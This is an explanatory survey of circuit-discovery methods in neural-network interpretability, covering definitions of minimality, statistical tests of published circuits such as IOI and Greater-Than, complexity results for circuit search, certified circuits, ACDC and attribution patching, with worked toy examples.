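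Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six nodes use exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so repeated terms cancel. The nodes are

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network combines all six with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if its nodes combine to x₂ for every input. The table shows how removing a single node affects five faithful circuits.

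| Circuit | Output after removing one node | Strictest grade |
|---|---|---|
| All six nodes | Without v₆: x₂, still correct. Without v₁: 0 | Quasi-minimal |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | Without v₁: 0. Without v₂ or v₃: x₁ ⊕ x₂. Without v₄ or v₅: x₁ | Locally minimal |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Without v₁: 0. Without v₂ or v₃: x₁ ⊕ x₂ | Locally minimal |
| {v₂, v₄} | Without v₂: x₁ ⊕ x₂. Without v₄: x₁ | Subset-minimal |
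| {v₁} | 0 | Smallest |

Hadad and colleagues use the five-node circuit as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. They point out that v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so a researcher can remove either pair. But removing any single node makes the output incorrect, so the circuit is locally minimal by their own definition. The full network is a better example, because a researcher can remove v₆ but not v₁.

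Neither the five-node circuit nor {v₁, v₂, v₃} is subset-minimal, since both contain {v₁}. The circuit {v₂, v₄} has no faithful proper subset, but it is twice as large as {v₁}. Removing nodes from {v₂, v₄} cannot produce {v₁}, because the two circuits share no nodes. Of the network's 64 subsets, 16 are faithful. All 16 are quasi-minimal, eight are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal and one is the smallest.

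Like {v₁, v₂, v₃}, Niels and Iván's set {A, +1, −1} is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because it contains a pair that can only be removed together. Hadad and colleagues construct a similar case from ordinary neurons, in which two neurons compute the same value and the output adds one and subtracts the other. If adding components never made a faithful circuit unfaithful, every locally minimal circuit would also be subset-minimal. Cancellation violates this condition, since adding +1 alone to {A} makes it unfaithful.

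Researchers do not always distinguish between these meanings. *Criterion C4*, a guide to reporting circuits, requires "the smallest set of components satisfying sufficiency" but tests this by ablating one component at a time. This test establishes only local minimality, so the five-node XOR circuit would pass it.

Wang and colleagues define minimality differently. The combination of C₁ and C₂ meets their criterion but is not even quasi-minimal, because the model can lose any single component and still do the task. Their criterion excludes components that never matter but allows any redundancy the model contains, whereas the four grades of Hadad and colleagues favor circuits without redundancy. A researcher who wants every mechanism the model could use is therefore looking for a different circuit from one who wants the fewest components that work.

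### Statistical tests of six circuits

"Small" and "large" in Wang and colleagues' criteria need a point of reference. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied one with statistical tests that do not require a search over subsets K. They began with three strict criteria:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
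- **Independence.** After ablation of the circuit, the remaining network's score should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge.

To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, they added a random path through the network to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. An edge of the original circuit counted as unnecessary if there was significant evidence that its effect exceeded fewer than 90% of these reference effects.

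Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic and came from Tracr models, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of characters that are "x". Researchers had discovered the other four (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and induction) in trained models. The induction task is to continue a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

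| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Reported inconsistently |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The main results list Docstring as passing the minimality test, but the appendix states that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed, and that fewer than half of the Docstring edges stood out from the reference edges.

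All four discovered circuits failed the equivalence test by a wide margin. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, Docstring on 10%, Greater-Than on 7% and induction on 3%. The test ignores the size of the gap, so a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail completely. A flawed circuit could also pass the equivalence or independence test, since passing only requires that the test find no significant evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often flawed circuits would pass.

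They also ran two more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, even though the IOI circuit has only about 3% of them. The Docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

The other lenient test compared the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random circuit of the same size. Ablating each of the four discovered circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any of the model's edges, this was no longer true for the Docstring circuit. With counterfactual replacement values, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating just the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This did not happen with zero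 ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge it.

Finally, Shi and colleagues removed edges from the published circuits, starting with those that had the least effect. The Greater-Than circuit was just as faithful without about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit could lose about 20% with little effect. Faithfulness on IOI rose and fell as they removed edges, which they relate to heads that work against the correct answer.

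The IOI result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the circuit mattered, because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and could choose a K for each one, whereas Shi and colleagues tested single edges with the rest of the circuit intact. A head can matter even if some of its edges do not. And a backup head contributes little while the regular name mover heads are working, so its edges can look unnecessary in Shi and colleagues' test even though the head passes Wang and colleagues' criterion.

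## The cost of exact search, and what solvers can do

Shi and colleagues showed that the published IOI circuit contains more than it needs by removing edges from it. Showing that a circuit is the smallest in the whole model is much harder, because a smaller one might share no components with it. There are too many subsets to try them all, but we can use complexity theory to determine whether a cleverer method could avoid doing so.

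### How hard the problem is

A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Theorists call problems with such a method tractable. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. One example is whether a network has a faithful circuit of at most 20 neurons for a given input. The evidence is the circuit itself, and checking it takes one run of the network. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most theorists believe none exists.

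A stricter requirement is that the circuit match the network on every possible input. With 100 binary inputs there are about 10³⁰ cases, so even checking a proposed circuit becomes a search for an input on which it fails. Problems of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" belong to a class called *Sigma-2*. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes this class as NP with the addition of a device that instantly solves any NP problem. The hardest problems in Sigma-2 are almost certainly harder than the NP-complete ones.

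In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out which complexity classes circuit search falls into. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components. A circuit had to reproduce the network's output exactly with all other neurons removed, which amounts to zero ablation. The table gives their main results.

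| Task | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faithful circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2 |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Count the faithful circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

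"Hard" here means at least as hard as every problem in the class. #P is the counting counterpart of NP, and theorists believe it is harder even than Sigma-2. Adolfi and colleagues studied counting because a heuristic is more likely to find a faithful circuit if there are many of them, but counting them is itself intractable.

The problem is also NP-complete for a known set of inputs when activation patching replaces zero ablation. This matters because researchers usually test circuits on a fixed set of prompts.

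In Adolfi and colleagues' proof for one input, the difficulty comes from the *clique* problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains k vertices that are all connected to each other. For any graph, they build a neural network with an input neuron, an output neuron, one neuron for each vertex and one for each edge. The input neuron activates all the vertex neurons. An edge neuron is active only if the neurons for both its endpoints are active. The output neuron is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are, which is the number of edges among k fully connected vertices.

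If k = 3 and the graph has at least three edges, the full network fires. A faithful circuit then needs the input neuron, the output neuron, three edge neurons and the vertex neurons at the ends of those edges. A limit of eight neurons leaves room for only three vertex neurons, and three edges among three vertices form a triangle. An eight-neuron circuit therefore exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle. The same construction works for any k, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also find cliques quickly.

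### Shallow networks, small circuits and approximate answers

An exponential running time can be tolerable if the exponential part depends only on a quantity that stays small. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of choosing k vertices that touch every edge of a graph. A known method takes time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, so with k = 10 the exponential factor is about 1,000 no matter how large the graph is. Theorists call such a problem *fixed-parameter tractable*.

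The clique problem almost certainly has no method of this kind. A graph of 1,000 vertices has about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of 10 to check, and the exponent grows with k. Circuit search is *fixed-parameter intractable* in the same sense. Adolfi and colleagues proved this for the network's depth, its largest weight and bias, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and the size of the circuit. Keeping the network shallow does not help, because the networks built from graphs have only four layers, and neither does looking only for very small circuits. Limiting the total number of neurons does help, but only because it makes trying every subset feasible.

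Depth can still matter for other questions about a network. Barceló and colleagues studied the problem of computing the smallest number of input features that must change to alter a network's decision. Under standard assumptions and a limit on the precision of the weights, they found this problem strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

Adolfi and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time method cannot guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage the user chooses. They also ruled out polynomial-time methods that fail in only a few cases or are right with high probability, and methods that are always right and usually fast. All these results assume the standard conjectures of complexity theory.

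### What this means for trained networks

NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to search. The proof uses networks built to encode arbitrary graphs, which networks are not normally trained to do. Many NP-complete problems are also manageable in practice. For example, *SAT solvers*, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, often work well on practical problems even though their task is NP-complete. Since circuit search for one input is in NP, it could be translated into a formula and given to a SAT solver. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this but did not try it. If the standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, circuit search for all inputs cannot be translated efficiently into such a formula.

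Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier. If a network contains many redundant circuits for a behavior, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them, but each circuit is then a competing explanation. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against such a helpful structure, citing experiments in which heuristics returned circuits that were unfaithful or too large. This evidence is weak because a poor result can come from the test rather than the difficulty of the search, as it did with the Tracr models.

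The theorems also require a circuit to reproduce a yes-or-no output exactly, while most researchers accept an average score within some tolerance. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether tolerating errors in the output makes the search easier. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results apply to searches over their individual neurons, but they are less informative about searches over whole attention heads.

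### The same question about inputs

Related results concern input features instead of components. Barceló and colleagues studied *sufficient reasons*, which are sets of feature values that fix a model's decision whatever the other features are. In their example, an automated journal editor rejects any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. For multilayer perceptrons, finding a sufficient reason with at most k features is Sigma-2-complete. Even checking a proposed reason is *coNP-complete*: a counterexample quickly proves that the reason is insufficient, but no short proof that a reason is sufficient is known. With no hidden layers the task is easy, because one can rank the features by how strongly they favor the decision and take the top k. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that a single hidden layer makes it NP-hard.

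For a single input, finding a sufficient reason is harder than finding a faithful circuit because the omitted features can take any value, while an ablated neuron has one fixed value.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, considers which inputs a fixed system could lose entirely without changing any of its decisions. Suppose a controller with two sensors brakes on the reading 00, steers on 01, and continues on 10 or 11. The controller needs both sensors if all four readings can occur, but either one is enough if only 00 and 11 can occur.

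If every combination of input values can occur, exactly one smallest set of inputs preserves all decisions, and it consists of the inputs that can change a decision on their own. Checking whether a single input is removable is still coNP-complete when a compact program computes the decisions. If some combinations cannot occur, several sets may work, and deciding whether one fits within a given size becomes Sigma-2-complete.

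Simas tested this on a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, and five different sets of 11 worked. Over all 4¹⁶ combinations, about 4.3 billion, the tree needed 15 blocks, and only one set of 15 worked. Simas covered all the combinations by comparing the tree's 121 leaves instead of running each combination. Many combinations do not look like handwriting, so the larger set may be more than a user needs.

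Simas treats this as a different task from choosing a circuit, and the guarantee of a single smallest set does not extend to circuits. The XOR network in the previous section had five subset-minimal circuits, even though a faithful circuit had to be correct on every input. But the digit classifier shows that a set can pass every test on a sample and still be too small for the full range of inputs.

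### Binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit

A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. Adolfi and colleagues find one for a given input by binary search:

1. Put the n components in any order. Removing none of them leaves the full model, which is faithful. Removing all of them leaves an empty circuit, which we assume is unfaithful.
2. Remove the first half of the list and test what remains.
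3. If the result is faithful, the next test removes more components. If it is unfaithful, the next test removes fewer. In either case, choose the point halfway between the largest removal known to work and the smallest known to fail.
4. Stop when these two removals differ by a single component. The circuit that still contains this component is faithful, and removing the component breaks it.

Each test halves the remaining range, so the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would require only 15 tests, compared with 32,491 for a pass that tests each edge once. Repeating such passes until no single component can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but Hadad and colleagues point out that this can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of components. For GPT-2 small, the upper limit is about 528 million tests.

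This faster search may return a circuit that is far too large. In the XOR network, only v₁ is needed to compute x₂. If v₁ comes first in the order, the search tests removing v₁, v₂ and v₃ together, then v₁ alone, and the output is wrong both times. It then stops and returns all six nodes, with v₁ as the component whose removal breaks the circuit. This result is correct but does not simplify the network. A better order, perhaps one based on gradients, can lead to a smaller circuit, but the method does not guarantee one.

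### When one greedy pass is enough

A greedy pass starts with the full model, tries removing each component once, and keeps a component only if removing it would break faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues prove that this pass ends in a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Without monotonicity, the pass gives a much weaker guarantee.

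To see why, suppose the final circuit C had a smaller faithful circuit C′ inside it. Take a component in C but not in C′. When the pass tested this component, the circuit still contained all of C, so removing the component would have left a set containing C′. By monotonicity, that set would have been faithful, and the pass would have removed the component. But the component is in C, so C′ cannot exist.

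Common tests of faithfulness are not monotonic, partly because components can cancel each other. For example, Wang and colleagues' naive IOI circuit came closer to the full model's score than the 26-head circuit that contains it. With a tolerance of 0.2, only the smaller circuit would be faithful.

Hadad and colleagues identify a stricter test that is monotonic. The circuit's output must stay close to the model's for every input in one region, even when the removed components are set to any values they could have on inputs in a second region. Adding a component back gives it its actual value on the current input. If that value was already an allowed replacement, the larger circuit can only produce outputs that the smaller one could also produce, so its worst error cannot be greater.

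This argument requires that the region supplying the replacement values include the region of inputs, and that any values the components can take separately also be possible together. The second condition is hard to meet. Two neurons that always have the same value violate it, because no input gives them different values, and we would expect a redundant network to contain such duplicates.

### Finding the smallest circuit through blocking sets

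A subset-minimal circuit may still be larger than the smallest one. To look for the smallest, Hadad and colleagues use *blocking sets*, sets of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. If faithfulness is monotonic, they can check whether a set is blocking with one test, by removing it from the full model and seeing whether the rest is faithful. If the rest is unfaithful, so is every circuit inside it.

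A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is a smallest circuit. This holds because the faithful circuits are exactly the hitting sets. A faithful circuit must contain a member of every blocking set, since otherwise it would survive the removal of one. Conversely, if a set C is unfaithful, removing everything outside C breaks the model, so the components outside C form a blocking set, and C contains none of them.

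Suppose a model has four components, A, B, C and D. D writes the answer, and it can get the information it needs either from A alone or from B and C together. The subset-minimal circuits are {A, D} and {B, C, D}. A greedy pass that starts with A removes it, because B and C still supply the information, and then has to keep the other three. It returns {B, C, D}, even though {A, D} is smaller.

The method based on blocking sets starts with single components and moves on to larger sets, skipping any that contain a known blocking set. After each round, it computes the smallest hitting set for the blocking sets found so far and tests whether that hitting set is faithful.

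| Round | Sets removed from the model | Blocking sets found | Smallest hitting set so far | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | {D} | {D} | No |
| 2 | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C} | {A, D} | Yes |

After the first round, we know only that a faithful circuit must contain D. The second round shows that it must also contain A or B, and A or C. Adding A meets both requirements, while a circuit without A would need both B and C. Since {A, D} is faithful, the search can stop with a proof that no smaller faithful circuit exists. The search took nine faithfulness tests, while testing every subset would take 16.

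Even if the search stops early, the size of the current hitting set is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, so a circuit of that size found by another method must be optimal. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often do it. The number of possible blocking sets is a more serious obstacle. A network with 31 neurons has at most 4,991 sets of up to three components, while the edges of GPT-2 small form about 5.7 trillion such sets.

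### Certified circuits in small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested these ideas on four image networks. They used a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region. To compare a circuit with the full model, they joined the two into one network with a shared input. The verifier then tried to prove that their outputs never differed by more than a set tolerance. For the three classifiers, they compared the logit of the correct class.

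The main experiment ran the greedy pass twice on each small batch of images. The first version tested each removal only on the images themselves, with zero ablation. The second allowed a removal only if the verifier could certify it for every input in a small region around each image. The percentages show how often the first version's circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, sampled | Held over the region | Average circuit size, certified | Average time to certify |
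|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search guaranteed that the certified circuits held in 100% of cases by rejecting any removal that the verifier could not certify. The informative results are the sampled circuits' failure rate and the small number of extra components needed to prevent those failures. The sampled searches took less than half a second on average.

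A second experiment varied the replacement values instead of the inputs. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed within the tolerance across the whole range of replacement values in 33% to 63% of cases. Certified circuits again did so in all cases and were about the same size, but certification took an average of 90 minutes on CIFAR-10.

The similarity in size depends on the region being small. On MNIST, the main experiment allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Requiring a guarantee over a wide region may therefore leave very few neurons to remove. The similarity also depends on the test. When a circuit only had to preserve half of the model's margin between the top two classes, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits held,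 but the certified ones were more than twice as large (12.0 neurons compared with 5.2).

Hadad and colleagues also compared the search methods on 50 single MNIST images, requiring robustness to changes in both the inputs and the replacement values. Binary search was the fastest but left the largest circuits, while the greedy pass took longer and found smaller ones. The search through blocking sets, limited to sets of at most three neurons, was the slowest. In some runs, though, its lower bound matched the size of the greedy circuit, which proved that no smaller circuit existed.

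These methods are far from usable on language models. Certifying the MNIST circuits took about 20 seconds per neuron tested. At that rate, one greedy pass over the edges of GPT-2 small would take about a week, and each query would be much harder because the model is much larger. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifying transformers is still a major challenge. It is also less clear what to certify for text. A small region around an image contains images that look almost the same, but text consists of separate tokens, so a prompt like "John gave a drink to" can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount.

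## Greedy removal of one component at a time

For language models, researchers use searches with much weaker guarantees. The best-known early one is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It automates the backward search that Wang and colleagues did by hand on IOI. Faster methods now exist, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* still used ACDC in 2026 to extract 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

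The user supplies a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ (tau). The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all activations. The current circuit C starts out as the full graph.
2. Visit the nodes one by one, starting at the output and ending at the input.
3. At each node, try the incoming edges one at a time. Overwrite the edge with its corrupted value, keep all earlier deletions in place, and compute the average KL divergence from the full model M.
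4. Delete the edge permanently if KL(M‖C without the edge) − KL(M‖C) < τ. Otherwise restore it.

Whatever remains after the last node is the circuit.

### A pass over six edges

In a toy network, heads A and B read the input, head C reads A and B, and the output reads B and C. A and B both give C the information it needs. The pass below uses τ = 0.05 and invented KL values.

| Edge tried | KL without the edge | Rise | Decision |
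|---|---|---|---|
| C → output | 0.78 | 0.78 | Keep |
| B → output | 0.02 | 0.02 | Delete |
| A → C | 0.03 | 0.01 | Delete |
| B → C | 0.80 | 0.77 | Keep |
| Input → B | 0.80 | 0.77 | Keep |
| Input → A | 0.03 | 0.00 | Delete |

The result is the chain input → B → C → output, with a KL divergence of 0.03. The last deletion was automatic because A had no outgoing edges left and could not affect the output. Working backward helps because once a node drops out, everything that affected the output only through that node drops out too.

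### The Greater-Than circuit

Conmy and colleagues' best-known result is on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model should continue with a number above 17. The corrupted prompts use a starting year that ends in 01, so almost any two-digit continuation is correct.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. But that circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so ACDC left out about three quarters of it. Some of those omissions may be correct, since Shi and colleagues later removed about half of the circuit's edges without making it less faithful.

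The run that kept 68 edges was also a favorable one. It used the difference in probability between right and wrong years instead of KL divergence, with τ = 0.01585. Conmy and colleagues also scored how well ACDC's circuits matched the hand-found one over a range of thresholds, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.85 with KL divergence and only 0.46 with the probability difference.

### Running time

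Testing each edge takes at least one forward pass over all the prompts, so a run on GPT-2 small needs about 32,000 passes. *Query Circuits* counts two passes per edge and reports that ACDC took about five hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to find a circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. Gradient methods took less than ten seconds.

Conmy and colleagues finished one IOI run in eight minutes on the same type of card, using 50 prompts and a coarser graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours, partly because of the software. Miller and colleagues wrote a much faster implementation whose running time does not depend on how many edges are kept.

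ACDC's running time also limits how many prompts a researcher can use. According to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), ACDC finds clearly better circuits when it has more examples, but soon becomes too slow. *PAHQ* (2025) does most of the arithmetic at lower precision, which cut the running time by about 80% and memory use by nearly a third, with a small loss of accuracy. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) suggests discarding most edges with a fast gradient estimate and running ACDC only on the rest.

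### What the threshold controls

In the toy network, lowering τ to 0.015 would keep the edge from B to the output, and raising it to 0.8 would delete all six edges. Conmy and colleagues' results on the Docstring task show how much the choice of τ matters in a trained model. The logit difference in this task compares the correct argument name with the wrong ones.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
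|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

With the higher threshold, ACDC returned a circuit very similar to the hand-found one. But both circuits favor a wrong name on average, so neither reproduces the behavior. The researchers who proposed the hand-found edges had no software for testing them. Agreement with a hand-found circuit is therefore weak evidence that a search has worked.

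On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 recovered nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It missed the heads that make the correct answer less likely. Lowering τ to 0.00398 recovered some of these, but the resulting circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not described.

No value of τ guarantees a faithful circuit. Step 4 compares each candidate with the current circuit rather than with the full model, so τ limits only the damage from each deletion, and deleting n edges can raise the KL divergence by up to nτ. In the run that kept 443 edges, ACDC deleted about 32,500, which gives a limit of 129. A circuit with a divergence anywhere near that would have nothing in common with the model. Researchers therefore have to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness separately, and they usually try many thresholds.

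### The order of visits

If ACDC had tried removing B → C before A → C in the toy network, it would have deleted B → C, because A still supplied the same information. The remaining circuit would have been input → A → C → output.

The backward pass fixes the order of the layers but not of the heads within a layer, which run in parallel and are numbered arbitrarily. Conmy and colleagues noticed that the order of the heads affected their results on the induction task, where they got better circuits by visiting each layer's heads in increasing numerical order.

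Chen and colleagues tested this on IOI in 2026. They changed only the order of the heads within each layer, keeping τ at 0.00398 and the layers in their usual order. The circuits had 353 edges on average and gave the correct name on about 91% of prompts. Only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one, so about half of a typical circuit depended on the order of the heads.

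With zero ablation the circuits were much larger, averaging 2,195 edges, and they overlapped even less, with 302 edges appearing in every run and 6,951 in at least one. Chen and colleagues do not say how many orders they tried, which matters because each additional run can only shrink the common set and enlarge the union. Still, the effect of order is large enough that an edge's absence from one ACDC circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

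A partial remedy is to try several orders. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) studied a transformer that predicts radar signals from a person's movements. They deleted components in eight random orders and kept the smallest circuit. This takes little compute for a model with 18 components, where even testing all 262,144 subsets would be conceivable. For the edges of GPT-2 small, eight orders would take eight times as long as one and still cover a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

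### Edges that matter only together

Single-edge tests would be enough if the effects of edges simply added up. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive how far two edges into the same component depart from this. Suppose patching one edge changes the component's input by a small amount d₁, and patching the other changes it by d₂. The effect of patching both, minus the two separate effects, is approximately

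d₁ᵀ Q d₂,

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the task score with respect to that input. If the score were a linear function of the input, Q would be zero and the effects would add. For an extreme case of the opposite, suppose the score is the product of two numbers that are both zero. Changing either number alone does nothing, but changing both to 0.1 raises the score to 0.01.

ACDC can detect some of these interactions because it tests each edge after removing others. In the toy network, it deletes A → C and then keeps B → C because the output now depends on it. The result therefore depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. For the same reason, ACDC reports only one of two interchangeable inputs, as Conmy and colleagues confirmed in a tiny transformer built for the purpose.

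Greedy removal misses other joint effects. If two edges cancel each other, ACDC keeps both, a problem that Hadad and colleagues avoid by requiring a monotonic test of faithfulness. ACDC can also wrongly delete edges that have little effect individually but a large effect together. With τ = 0.05, it would delete twenty edges that each raise the KL divergence by 0.04, for a total of 0.8, the same increase as deleting the whole toy network.

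### Searching over groups of heads

The alternative is to test groups of components instead of single ones. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, do this for attention heads. Their target is the "(K, ε)-minimum sufficient head circuit", the smallest set of heads H such that, after removing all of H from the model, restoring any K of its heads brings back enough of the performance. Formally, for every subset H′ of H with K heads,

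s((M∖H) ∪ H′) ≥ s(B) + ε · (s(M) − s(B)),

where s is the task score, M is the full model and B is a weakened model that serves as the baseline. With ε = 0.25, the restored heads must recover a quarter of the difference between B and M.

Any set of exactly K heads meets this condition, since restoring all of them gives back the full model. The definition therefore only makes sense together with another property that Chowdhary and colleagues list, that the model performs poorly without H. H is then a group of heads that the model needs as a whole, but whose members can largely replace one another. It is not strictly a sufficient set, because the heads outside H stay active.

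Chowdhary and colleagues approximate the smallest such set in two phases. The first narrows the search to certain layers:

1. Remove all heads in five adjacent layers, measure the drop in the score, and repeat for every group of five adjacent layers.
2. Rate each layer by the smallest drop among the groups that include it. The heads in the top quarter of layers become the candidates, and the model without them is the baseline B.

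The second phase removes candidates in batches:

1. Draw ten random subsets, each containing half of the candidates. Add each subset back to B separately and find the one with the lowest score.
2. If that score is below the required level, discard every head in the subset. Otherwise, halve the subset size.
3. Repeat until random subsets of K = 10 heads pass.

The idea is that a group that fails to restore the performance must consist mostly of unimportant heads. Each round takes only ten evaluations regardless of how many heads the model has, and the outcome doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered. But a discarded group may include a few important heads. Chowdhary and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about how unimportant heads are distributed, that the expected number of useless groups left undetected falls exponentially as the search draws more samples. Their proof does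 not limit how many important heads the search discards.

They ran the search 20 times per task on Gemma-9B, a Google language model with about 9 billion parameters. The tasks were sums, short word problems, and distinguishing correct from incorrect grammar ("that actress" and "that actresses"). The score was the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations, compressed to at most five dimensions, rather than the accuracy of the model's own answers. It therefore shows whether the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

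| Task | Full model | Without the candidate layers' heads | Required with ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The last column is calculated from the formula and shows that "sufficient" is a low standard here. Guessing would be right half the time, and a group of heads counts as sufficient on sums at 66% accuracy, although the full model reaches 99%.

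The heads selected for grammar were mostly in the first seven layers. Those for word problems clustered in the first four layers and around layers 11 to 20, while those for sums were spread across the network. Different tasks shared few of their most consistently selected heads, even when both tasks were arithmetic.

The exact heads varied from trial to trial. Chowdhary and colleagues take this as a sign that several circuits may do each task equally well, although the results of a search that samples ten subsets per round would vary somewhat even if there were only one such circuit.

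## Estimating importance from gradients: attribution patching

ACDC runs at least one forward pass for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, proposed by Neel Nanda, instead uses one gradient calculation to estimate the result of activation patching for every component at once. The estimates are rough, and most later work on the method deals with the cases where they fail.

### One gradient for every component

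Let M(a) be the task score on the clean prompt as a function of one component's activation a, with everything after that component recomputed as normal. Let a′ be the component's activation on the corrupted prompt. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a). A first-order Taylor expansion treats M as a straight line near a:

M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The effect of the patch is therefore approximately

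(a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the change in the score per unit change in each number in a. Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, (2.0, −1.0) on the clean prompt and (0.5, −0.6) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (1.5, 0.5). The estimated effect of patching in the corrupted output is −1.5 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = −2.05. If patching the head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.0, as in the first worked example, the true effect is −2.5 and the estimate is somewhat too small in magnitude.

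Three passes through the model give all the values in the formula. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives a′ for every component, and a forward pass on the clean prompt gives a. A backward pass then works from the score back through the layers, as in training. It has to compute the gradient at every activation on its way to the early layers, so one backward pass gives all the gradients. Each component then needs only one multiplication and sum.

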